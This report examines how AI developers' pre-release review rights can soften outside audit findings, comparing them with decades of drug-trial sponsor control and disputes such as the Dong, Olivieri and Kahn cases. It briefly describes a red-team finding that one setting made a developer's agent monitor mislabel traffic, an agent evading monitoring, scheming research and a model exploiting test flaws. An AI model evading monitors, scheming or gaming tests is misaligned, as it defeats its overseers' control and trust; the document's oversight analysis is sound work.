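# Keeping AI audit reports honest when the audited company reviews them before release

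## What is pre-release review, and why do audited companies ask for it?

Pre-release review is any right an audited company has to see or act on an outside evaluator's report before the public can read it. In AI, the audited companies are the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluators test those models and, increasingly, examine how the companies use and guard them internally. A developer normally gives an evaluator access to unreleased models or internal records under a contract, in which the two sides agree on what the company may do to the report.

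Suppose a developer has told the public that its monitoring software catches unauthorised actions by its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). An evaluator working in the developer's offices then finds, in the agents' confidential logs, an unauthorised action that the software missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly this example of a finding that a developer may not want published. Under the contract, the developer reads the draft two weeks before publication. Whether the public learns of the missed action depends on what else the developer is allowed to do in those two weeks.

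### What each right lets the company change

The rights below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest. A contract can combine several of them.

| Right | What the company may do | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | See the draft, or learn the publication date | Nothing in the report, though it can prepare its staff, lawyers and press statement |
| Factual review | Point out errors | Only what the evaluator agrees is wrong |
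| Attached reply | Publish its answer with the report | What readers see beside the finding |
| Capped delay | Hold back publication up to a fixed limit | The date |
| Redaction right | Remove non-public information | How much of the evidence readers see, and sometimes the finding itself |
| Edits to wording | Rewrite sentences | The strength and tone of the finding |
| Approval right | Refuse publication of the report or a passage | Whether the finding appears at all |
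| Silent exit | Withdraw before publication without the public learning that it took part | Whether anyone knows that an evaluation took place |

Factual review and edits to wording can look alike from outside, since in both cases the company sends back a marked-up draft. The difference is who decides what changes. Under factual review, the company might write that the monitor was down for maintenance on the day in question, and the evaluator checks this and decides whether to change the sentence. A company with a right to edit wording can itself change "the monitor failed" to "the monitor has room to improve", even though the facts are the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors, provided that they gain no undue influence over the conclusions.

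A capped delay is often harmless, but new AI models come out quickly, and a two-month wait can mean that a warning about a model is published only after the model is released. Without a cap, the company could block a report by delaying it indefinitely.

Redaction rights vary most with how they are worded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to third parties, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues endorse this proposal in outline. A broader clause would let the company remove anything non-public. In the example, everything the evaluator knows about the missed case comes from non-public logs, so the company could delete the finding, and its redaction right would in effect be an approval right. The evaluator can partly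 remedy this with a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company reviews and approves evaluators' publications to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Redaction and factual review serve these same purposes, but a right to approve publications gives the company more power than either purpose requires.

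Silent exit comes last because it leaves the public unaware that there was anything to report. Developers had this option in the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues also describe a milder exit clause, under which the company can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. The order at the top of the scale is debatable. A company with only a silent exit option cannot change the report's wording, but an evaluator who fears losing the company may soften it without being asked.

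### Control over scope and future access

Before a report is written, a company can also shape it by setting the scope, which is the questions, dates, systems and records that the evaluator may examine. If the scope in the example had ended a week before the missed case, the evaluator would have published an accurate report with no bad news, and the company would have had no reason to change it.

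Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers that commission evaluations case by case may also be more willing to do so when they expect a good result.

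The company also has leverage because it controls the evaluator's future access, and how much leverage depends on the evaluator. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. Others are commercial, such as the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Governments also run institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes can help in classified and highly specialised areas where, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer may not have the data or expertise to test its own model. A nonprofit that can't offer such data or expertise has less to bargain with, and a commercial evaluator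 may stand to lose fees as well as access.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but evaluators still hope to be invited back, and the developer decides whom to invite. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Most of this is evidence of incentives rather than of softened reports, but METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of its pilot and smaller judgement calls.

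Confidentiality duties also apply outside the report. METR's internal policy is that staff should base any comments on AI developers only on public information. This protects the companies' secrets and prevents an evaluator who has accepted a redaction from hinting at the missing material in an interview.

### The company's reasons

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of the company's computing power and training among the things the company cannot share publicly, and a competitor could plainly use them. Evaluators inside a company also learn things outside their assignment by overhearing conversations, glimpsing other systems and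 talking to staff who speak freely, and they may work for a rival next. Even harmless-looking numbers can reveal secrets. For example, researchers can work out internal details of a model, such as its size, from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. METR guards against leaks by sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality and referring to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda".

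Security is a separate reason for review, because a report that explains exactly how a monitor missed something also explains how to evade it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 found that changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic and become much less likely to check it. A company has a strong case for fixing such a flaw before the details are public. That case weakens once the flaw is fixed, which can happen quickly. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

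Some material stays dangerous for longer, and evaluators readily agree to withhold it. In a post summarised by UK AISI (the British institute), the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It would still withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber test data, along with insights into how to break a model's safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Anthropic (2025) cited both misuse and commercial sensitivity when it redacted its own pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. For the commercial material, it also weighed whether the public benefit of disclosure justified the exposure.

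Agent logs and staff messages can also contain other people's personal information, and a company that has promised confidentiality to its customers and suppliers cannot waive that promise on their behalf. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes tiered reports for cases that involve both a developer and a business using its model. Each would receive the findings about its own system, and neither would see the other's confidential information.

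Companies also have legal reasons to ask for review. A publicly traded company has to control when market-moving information comes out and who holds it beforehand, and a serious finding about a flagship model could qualify. Advance notice and a fixed publication date largely meet that need. Litigation is harder to manage. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to produce a security consultant's forensic report. A developer's lawyers will therefore read an evaluator's draft as possible evidence in a future lawsuit, even if nobody intends to publish it.

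Evaluators also make mistakes, some of them large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first indicated that the model could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR's evaluation included this correction, so the case shows how large an error can be, but not that company review catches it. Evaluators can also underestimate a model if a missing file makes a task impossible or a small computing budget hides an ability. In one set of cyberattack tests by the British institute, raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%. The developer often knows best how its model should be set up, which is a good reason to let it comment before publication.

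All these reasons support some form of notice, correction, delay or redaction. The argument for stronger rights is that developers may be less willing to take part without them. While evaluation is voluntary, developers that let evaluators in take on legal and reputational risks that developers that refuse access avoid. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, warn that this could leave fewer developers willing to take part, or lead them to grant shallower access, and they acknowledge that an exit clause could make participation easier to agree to. They also hold that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could never uncover anything improper would give no assurance.

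### What an evaluator can report without access

An evaluator could avoid most of these difficulties by refusing confidential material and testing only publicly available products. It would not have to show anyone a draft, but it would have much less to report. Safeguards on public products can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can leave the evaluator with too few trials for a reliable result. The evaluator also could not test models that a company uses only internally. METR described the monitoring flaw at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

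Even testing a finished model may not reveal what happened during its training. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear, so someone who tests only the released version would miss them. The evaluator in the opening example likewise needed the logs to reach the finding, and could get them only through the contract.

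### Why drug trials are the precedent, and where they differ

Medicine has used a similar arrangement for decades. A sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, pays for a clinical trial and supplies the drug. An investigator, often at a university hospital, runs the trial under a contract that may give the sponsor a say over publication. No other field has such a full record of the effects. Researchers have studied the contracts, lawsuits have made internal company documents public, and anyone can check journal articles about many trials against public registers and regulators' files. AI evaluations usually aren't listed in any register, so outsiders may not notice when one goes unpublished.

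In both medical trials and AI evaluations, the party with the most to lose from a bad result also controls the money, the material or the access. But researchers normally fix a trial's question in advance and answer it with a measurement, which makes it possible to count how many favourable and unfavourable results were published. AI evaluations are few, use different methods and often end in a judgement, so a rate of suppression from medicine would not carry over to them.

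Drug regulators can also see results that a sponsor keeps out of the journals, because drugs need approval before sale. The United States made that approval mandatory after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, as Brundage and colleagues recount. AI mostly lacks this protection. A suppressed AI finding may never reach a regulator, and in that respect suppression could do more damage than in medicine.

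AI companies have a stronger case for secrecy than drug manufacturers do. A manufacturer has usually disclosed a drug in a patent before the large trials begin, and a finding that the drug does not work would not help a criminal. An AI evaluation can contain unpatented methods and instructions for defeating safeguards, so rules that suit drug trials may leave AI developers too little room to redact.

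Delay does more harm in AI auditing than in clinical trials. A trial result can stay useful for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Evidence is also easier to lose in an AI audit. A clinical investigator who falls out with a sponsor still has the records of the hospital's own patients, while an AI evaluator who worked on company laptops, with no right to take copies away, may have no evidence left to support a publication.

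## How much control did drug-trial contracts give sponsors?

An investigator who still has the hospital's patient records may have signed away the freedom to publish them. Outsiders rarely see trial contracts, so researchers have mostly studied sponsors' control through ethics committees, which must approve a trial's protocol before the trial can start. The protocol sets out how the investigators will run the trial, and it often includes the terms on publishing.

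Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials for *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006), the Danish version of a letter in JAMA. Committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995, and all 44 had led to a publication. Under 22 of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as requirements that the sponsor review the manuscript or that the manuscript represent the sponsor's views (Health Care Renewal, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"*, 2006). Only four contained no constraint.

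Sponsors also had power over the trials themselves. In 16 trials the sponsor could see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. If a sponsor stops a disappointing trial early, there may be no manuscript, so the sponsor would not need to block publication.

Gøtzsche and colleagues found no mention of these facts in the trial reports, although *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) notes that one article disclosed the sponsor's access to accumulating results. The researchers found similar terms in 44 protocols from 2004, of which 61% gave the sponsor ownership or approval rights and 32% contained other constraints. Gornall reports that a national drug industry body accused the researchers of scientific misconduct.

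The figure of 22 counts protocols that gave the sponsor ownership of the data or an explicit right to refuse publication. Ownership lets a sponsor put legal obstacles in an investigator's way, but it is not an explicit right to refuse publication, so fewer than 22 protocols may have contained that right.

### Could sponsors refuse publication, or only comment?

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, collected 647 protocols of trials with company involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publishing. The researchers planned to count companies that could disapprove a submission separately from companies that could at least review it and comment. But the wording of the protocols was so ambiguous that they merged the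 two categories after a comment from a peer reviewer.

Their main result, 393 of 456 protocols (86%), therefore covers everything from a chance to comment to a veto, so it isn't the share of trials that a company could suppress. The ambiguity is itself a problem, because an investigator who can't tell whether the sponsor's objection is binding may need a lawyer to find out.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, did distinguish the right to review a manuscript from the power to require changes, in a smaller and newer sample. They used freedom of information requests to ask for protocols, publication agreements and patients' consent forms, and obtained documents on 42 trials with company involvement that Danish committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. The sponsor could review manuscripts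 in 30 of the 42 trials. In 13 of those 30, a little under half, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, while in 14 they were free to reject them. The sample is small and the researchers had to use judgement, though they gave doubtful documents the more favourable reading.

Restrictions of some kind were common in all three studies, as these figures for company-sponsored trials show.

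| Study | Trials approved in | Protocols examined | Protocols with a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 2000–03 | 547 | 383 (70%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 2012–13 | 32 | 29 (91%) |

The Kasenda figure is lower because 130 of the 547 protocols contained nothing about publishing terms. Of the other 417, 92% had a restriction. Some of the 130 trials may have had terms in a separate contract. Peter Gøtzsche is an author of both Danish studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the similar share Kasenda and colleagues found in three other countries.

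Restrictions were much rarer when a company supported a trial but did not run it. Kasenda and colleagues found 39 such trials with publishing terms. Companies supplied drugs or logistical support in all of them but had a right to review or disapprove manuscripts in only ten. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found an explicit restriction in one of ten partly sponsored trials. Many investigators who depended on a company for a drug kept full publication rights, which is encouraging for AI evaluators. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a company may care less about the results of a trial it did not start.

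### What the clauses allowed

Some of the clearest contract wording comes from Coca-Cola, in five research agreements with universities in the United States and Canada. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Always read the small print*, found them among 87,013 pages that U.S. Right to Know, a California consumer advocacy group, obtained through 129 freedom of information requests sent to public bodies in five countries between 2015 and 2018. Ruskin co-directs the group, but the paper describes the terms as in line with other companies' standard agreements.

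A review clause requires the investigator to send the sponsor a manuscript before submitting it to a journal, and the review period is how long the sponsor has to respond. Under one agreement for a University of South Carolina study of energy balance, Coca-Cola's comments were binding only if they concerned confidential information, which the company could redact. Confidential information included its products, marketing plans, public relations plans and the study protocol. Including the protocol is especially awkward because readers need to know a study's design to judge its results.

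A patent delay gives the sponsor time to apply for a patent before an article makes the invention public. The South Carolina agreement capped this delay at 120 days. Kasenda and colleagues accept a pending patent application as grounds for a temporary delay, but not for withholding results completely. They say a general reference to confidentiality justifies neither. In the newer Danish sample, the sponsor could delay publication in 21 of 42 trials.

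A multi-site embargo stops each hospital in a large trial from publishing its own patients' results before the combined results are out. This is reasonable because one hospital's patients may by chance do much better or worse than the rest, and Kasenda and colleagues consider an embargo appropriate until the main results appear. But if the embargo has no end date, a sponsor can keep every hospital from publishing by never releasing the combined results. US law requires sponsors to disclose restrictive agreements on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public trial register. In August 2009, 308 trials there had a restriction that did not fit the register's standard categories. For 153 of them, investigators had to wait for the multi-site results, and 65 entries had no time limit.

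Data ownership affects whether investigators can check the company's analysis or publish their own if the two disagree. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that the sponsor owned all the data in 20 of the 42 trials they examined and the investigators owned the data in six. The documents left ownership unclear in the other 16. The investigators did not clearly own the data in any of the 32 fully sponsored trials. No patient consent form stated who owned the data or that the investigators' right to publish was limited.

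Early termination can sometimes have the same effect as a veto. In 23 of the 42 Danish trials, the sponsor could stop the trial for any reason. Coca-Cola could end the South Carolina agreement without giving a reason, on 15 days' written notice, and require the return or destruction of its confidential information. A 2012 agreement with the Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana, for a study of drinks during exercise in the heat, was stricter. If Coca-Cola ended it early, the centre had to return the company's data and hand over all work in progress.

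The Pennington agreement is also hard to interpret. Until the centre delivered its final report, any publication needed written approval from both parties. Yet the same article of the contract allowed Coca-Cola only to review and comment on the content, not to approve it. Steele and colleagues argue that the company could prevent publication by terminating the study, recalling documents and withholding its consent. In a statement that the BMJ (2019) printed, Coca-Cola replied that it has no right to prevent publication and does not make funding depend on results. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the company had no general right to block a finished study but could end an unfinished one.

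Investigators could sometimes get a clause changed. John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto objected to a draft that would have let Coca-Cola approve or reject any communication about the grant or the related work. He called it "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant. After a long email exchange, Coca-Cola instead accepted a clause requiring both sides to consult each other in good faith.

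### What US medical schools would sign

Protocols may not contain all the terms that bind an investigator. In Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections*, Kevin Schulman of Duke University points out that contracts between sponsors and institutions, not the protocols that ethics boards approve, govern research. Schulman, Seils and colleagues therefore interviewed officials at 108 of 122 US medical schools for *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements between medical schools* (2002). The interviews ran from November 2001 to January 2002, soon after the editors of leading medical journals had issued new standards for investigators' independence.

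At the median school, only 1% of agreements required that multicentre study authors have independent access to all the trial data, according to Duke Health. For schools that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%. Most agreements did secure access to a school's own data, but an investigator can use that data to check only one site's share of the result.

In 2004, Michelle Mello and colleagues asked medical schools which clauses they would approve in drug-trial contracts, and 107 schools answered. According to Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish. The other 15%, or roughly 16 schools, would allow it, so a sponsor that insisted on such a clause could still find schools willing to sign.

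These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13 Danish trials in which investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. The countries and years differ, and administrators may describe a policy that is stricter than their office's actual contracts. The two American surveys are more consistent with each other. Schools defended the right to publish, but few agreements gave their investigators the full data needed to write an independent account of a multicentre trial.

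### Control through co-authorship and analysis

A sponsor may not need a publication clause if its employees help to write the article. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 recent late-stage trials from leading medical journals, all fully funded by companies and with at least one academic author. Company employees co-authored 173 of the articles (87%). Companies took part in the data analysis in 146 trials, and academics in only 79. Academics carried out every stage without the company or its contractors in just eight trials.

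Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academic authors, and 80 responded. Of these, 63 had signed an agreement with the company, and 46 of the agreements included terms on publication. Eight authors added that the company could review the manuscript but had no right to approve it. In six of those eight trials, however, company employees were co-authors, which Rasmussen and colleagues treat as an indirect approval right. That may slightly overstate the company's control, since a co-author who objects can withdraw and the others could in principle still submit the article. But if the company also holds the data and has done the analysis, the others may have little to submit.

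*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) found a similar pattern in the protocols and articles of 69 trials published in the Lancet. The sponsor had a co-author in 56 trials. It had to approve the manuscript in only three more, and had to review or comment on it in five, so a search for approval clauses alone would have missed most of the sponsors' influence.

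Articles were also unreliable about who had access to the data. Of the 69 Lancet protocols, 67 did not mention access for academic authors, yet 64 of the articles indicated that at least one academic author had it. In the later survey, five lead authors said they did not have the access their articles reported.

Some contributors were not named in the articles. For *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues went back to their 44 Danish trials and counted as ghost authors people who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript without credit. They found ghost authors in about three-quarters of the trials. Rasmussen and colleagues found evidence of ghost authors in 17 of 80 trials. The drop may be partly real, because more company employees are now named as authors, but the lower figure may also be an undercount, because a lead author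 may not know everyone who worked on an article.

Company involvement remains common in newer trials. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that among 600 of the most-cited trials from after 2018, 59% had company authors and 47% had company analysts. These figures don't show what the contracts allowed.

### How often did sponsors use these rights?

A contract clause doesn't prove that the sponsor used it, and the way researchers chose their trials makes such use harder to detect. All 44 of the older Danish trials had led to a publication, and Rasmussen and colleagues took theirs from journals, so neither sample could include a trial that a sponsor had completely blocked from publication.

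Kasenda and colleagues could include unpublished trials because they started from approved protocols and then searched for articles. By April 2013, they had found full journal articles for 60% of company-sponsored trials and the same share of investigator-sponsored trials with company support. A gap between the two groups would be likely if companies had routinely used their rights to block whole trials from publication. Articles had appeared for 61% of the trials in which the company could review or disapprove manuscripts, compared with 72% of those with no restriction. But only 39 trials had no restriction, so the difference could easily be chance. Counting articles also can't detect changes to their wording. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators what companies had done, and they drew no conclusion about how much the agreements affected publication.

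The lead authors whom Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed reported few problems. Of the 80 who answered, three reported a delay caused by the company and nine had disagreed with it, mostly over design and reporting. One wrote that the company wanted to "postpone and change the wording". Most described the disagreements as minor, and 67 of the 80 were working with the same company again or would do so. However, the survey covered only trials published in leading journals, and 120 of the 200 lead authors did not answer the questions.

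Steele and colleagues found no evidence in the emails that Coca-Cola had suppressed an unfavourable result. The company ended one programme at the University of South Carolina after months of silence, but nothing linked that decision to the findings. Schulman's survey of medical schools also documented no case of a drug maker refusing to publish, according to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*. Sponsors may have rarely used these powers. Steele and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers who know a company can end their study may soften their conclusions. The company would then have no reason to end the study.

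Readers of a journal article usually could not tell that a restriction existed. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 protocols with the resulting articles and found that 197 articles did not mention the publishing terms. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those contained a restriction.

Researchers who ask for the documents have also met obstacles. The Hospitalist reported that sponsors had redacted passages on data ownership and publication rights from the trial protocols that Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche obtained for a study published in 2018. Gøtzsche said the team could find no legitimate reason for the redactions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to read their 42 sets of documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses they counted.

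## What happened when sponsors used their control?

Ethics committees' files contain the clauses that gave sponsors control, but little evidence of how companies used them. Four disputes from the 1990s are better documented because the two sides ended up arguing in newspapers, inquiries and arbitration. Much of that record comes from the researchers, their universities and an academics' association, so it includes less from the sponsors' side.

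### Betty Dong's comparison of thyroid drugs

Synthroid is a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. In 1987 its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, wanted to prove that the drug worked better than its rivals. *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas* (Sternberg, 1997) reports that Flint picked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), knowing that she had already reported favourable findings about Synthroid. Flint paid $250,000, and the contract barred Dong's team from publishing without permission. Dong said in the Los Angeles Times' *Secrecy Is Often the Price of Medical Research Funding* (1999) that the clause had made her nervous, but that many people evidently signed such clauses. She did not know that UCSF's guidelines prohibited it.

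Dong's 24 patients took Synthroid, two generic versions and a cheaper branded rival in turn. By 1990 the team had concluded that all four worked equally well and that switching to the cheaper drugs could save the United States up to $356 million a year. Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had bought Flint and now owned Synthroid, the leading product in a $600 million market. Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, said that Boots spent the next four years trying to discredit the study and stop its publication. Boots also hired private investigators to check whether the team was leaking information to rivals, and they found no evidence that it was.

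In 1995, as JAMA prepared to publish the study, the company threatened to sue Dong and the university for breaking the contract. The university urged Dong to comply or fight the case without its support, according to *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), an account by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. She withdrew the article. The company later published its own critique of her work while doctors still could not read the study itself.

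In 1996, The Wall Street Journal ran a detailed story about the dispute. Sternberg credits that story with breaking the impasse, while Wiggin and Dana point to pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both may have mattered. Carter Eckert, president of Knoll Pharmaceutical, with which Boots had merged, wrote to JAMA that many doctors had accepted the newspaper's account as fact and that publication would let them judge the study for themselves. He added that the company now better understood the importance of academic freedom. The study appeared in April 1997, seven years after Dong had the results.

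The company never accepted her conclusion. It maintained that flaws in the method made any finding of equivalence impossible. The study was small, with 24 patients, although each of them tried every drug. Reviewers at the university and at JAMA found it sound enough to publish. The wider argument over how to compare thyroid drugs continued after Abbott Laboratories acquired Synthroid in 2001. Abbott and its supporters called the FDA's test of equivalence lax, and the consumer group Public Citizen rejected that charge in its *Testimony on Levothyroxine Sodium (Synthroid) Therapeutic Equivalence*. Such a disagreement was a reason to publish a reply next to the study, as Eckert more or less conceded in his letter.

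Synthroid was also exempt from FDA regulation at the time, because it was virtually identical to a natural hormone that doctors had used for decades. The FDA was therefore less of a safeguard than it is for most drugs.

### Nancy Olivieri's warnings about deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, in trials supported by its manufacturer, Apotex. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients and decided to warn them. Apotex objected, citing a contract she had signed in 1993 that prohibited disclosure "to any third party" without the company's permission (Schafer, 2020).

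The hospital's research ethics board also concluded that she had to disclose the risk, and she informed her patients and the regulators on its instructions. Apotex ended the trials and threatened legal action. When she identified a second risk, that liver damage progressed in patients taking the drug, the company sent more legal warnings. She published her concerns in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998, about two years after the first warning.

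Apotex may not have had the right it claimed. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) reports, in *Mix Money, Medical Research but Don't Ask Us to Take the Medication*, that one of Olivieri's contracts gave the company control over trial data until a year after the trials ended, but that the trials in which she discovered the risks had no confidentiality clause. If that is correct, Apotex used the terms of one study to suppress the results of another. Olivieri told the Los Angeles Times that the hospital's guidelines permitted her nondisclosure agreement but the University of Toronto's did not.

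Two inquiries then reached opposite conclusions about Olivieri's conduct. The hospital's board commissioned a review from Arnold Naimark, a former dean of medicine at the University of Manitoba, who reported in December 1998. He accused Olivieri of failing to protect her patients adequately and attributed the failure to concern about her own liability. He also found that confidentiality clauses in her consulting contract with Apotex conflicted with her duty to report serious adverse reactions to the ethics board.

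CAUT set up its own committee in 1999. Its three members worked without pay and insisted on measures to protect their independence, according to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*. After two years they exonerated Olivieri. They faulted Apotex for trying to prevent disclosure and to discredit her, and the hospital and university for not supporting her effectively. CAUT's *Report Vindicates Dr. Nancy Olivieri* adds that the committee found the misconduct allegations against her incorrect. Meanwhile, Apotex had cited the hospital's actions against her to defend its drug.

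Neither inquiry was commissioned by a neutral body, since the hospital was a party to the dispute and CAUT exists partly to defend academics. The CAUT committee's findings deserve more weight because it had two years to investigate, while Naimark reported within months of the dispute becoming public. However, the committee ruled on Olivieri's conduct and did not settle how useful the drug was. The FDA approved deferiprone in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. That supports Apotex's belief in the drug, but a useful drug can still have risks that patients in a trial should be told about.

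### James Kahn's trial of Remune

In the third dispute, the sponsor's main advantage was that it held the data. James Kahn, also of UCSF, led a trial of Remune, a treatment made from inactivated HIV that the Immune Response Corporation hoped would strengthen patients' immune systems. The trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 US medical centres. In May 1999 an independent monitoring board found no sign of clinical benefit in the interim data, and the researchers stopped the trial five months early. i-Base's *HIV-1 Immunogen fails to extend HIV progression-free survival* reports that 53 patients in each group had died or developed one of the illnesses the researchers were counting.

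The university described what happened next in *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000). In January 2000 the company told the researchers that it would not give them the final data and that its own consultant would do the analysis, although the protocol assigned that job to the study team. When the team objected, the company offered the data in exchange for a veto over publications. According to an earlier UCSF statement (2000), the company also wanted the article to include further analyses of its choosing.

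The researchers refused and wrote their article from the interim data, which they estimated contained 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression. They sent the company a draft on 4 July, received its comments on 8 August and on 23 August returned a revision that adopted some of them. The company began arbitration on 1 September to block publication, but JAMA published the article on 1 November. Rennie, the editor who had dealt with Dong's study, said the journal wanted to prevent the bias that arises when only results favourable to a sponsor are published.

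The company demanded between $7 million and $10 million in damages. Its shares fell 23% in a day, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*, so it had a large financial interest in how the public interpreted the result. This time the university filed a counterclaim, arguing that its agreements gave it the right to publish and that the company had wrongfully withheld the data. The company dropped its claim in September 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Immune Response Corp. Drops Suit Against UCSF* (2001).

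Immune Response had several objections to the article, some stronger than others. The main one involved roughly 250 patients whom the researchers had selected in advance for more frequent blood tests. The company's analysis showed a steeper fall in the amount of virus among those taking Remune, and its vice president, Ronald Moss, accused Kahn of cherry-picking by leaving this out. Kahn replied that the article did report on these patients, using the method specified in the protocol, and that this method showed no significant difference in the amount of virus. The company had chosen its time points after seeing the data. With enough time points to choose from, some will favour the drug by chance, so Kahn's argument was stronger. The company later published its own analysis separately.

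The company's complaint that investigators at the 77 sites had not reviewed the manuscript was even weaker. UCSF said that Kahn had repeatedly asked the company for the investigators' names and addresses so that he could send it to them, and that the company had refused.

*Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study* (James, 2000) raises a better objection, that so few patients became ill that the trial might have missed a real benefit. The planners had expected 6% of patients a year to develop AIDS or die, but new HIV drugs came into use and the rate fell to 0.73%, by the company's count. On that view the result was inconclusive, and Kahn went too far when he said in the university's press statement that the study "showed a product did not work". Huggett (2001) reports that a Spanish trial of Remune, at first considered a failure, was later found on review to have met its main goal for controlling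 the virus. None of this justified blocking the article. The company could have made the point about the low number of cases in a published reply, which would have left readers better informed.

### David Kern's report on a textile plant

David Kern's case is the most similar to that of an AI evaluator working on a developer's premises. Kern ran the occupational health service at Memorial Hospital of Rhode Island and taught at Brown University. In 1994 another doctor referred a textile worker with an unusual lung complaint to Kern, who asked to see the worker's factory. The factory's owner, Microfibres, made nylon flock, the short fibres that give some upholstery its velvety surface. Before the visit, the company asked him to sign a secrecy agreement. It covered trade secrets and secret process steps, including "the materials used and the products produced", according to CAUT's *Brown University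 Protects Company, Fires Researcher*.

More than a year later a second worker from the plant came to Kern with lung disease, and Microfibres asked Kern for help. Washko, Burkhart and Piacitelli report that in February 1996 the company, urged by a local occupational physician, also asked the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to investigate. Kern's team interviewed 165 current and former workers and found eight cases of a previously unknown disease, now called flock worker's lung.

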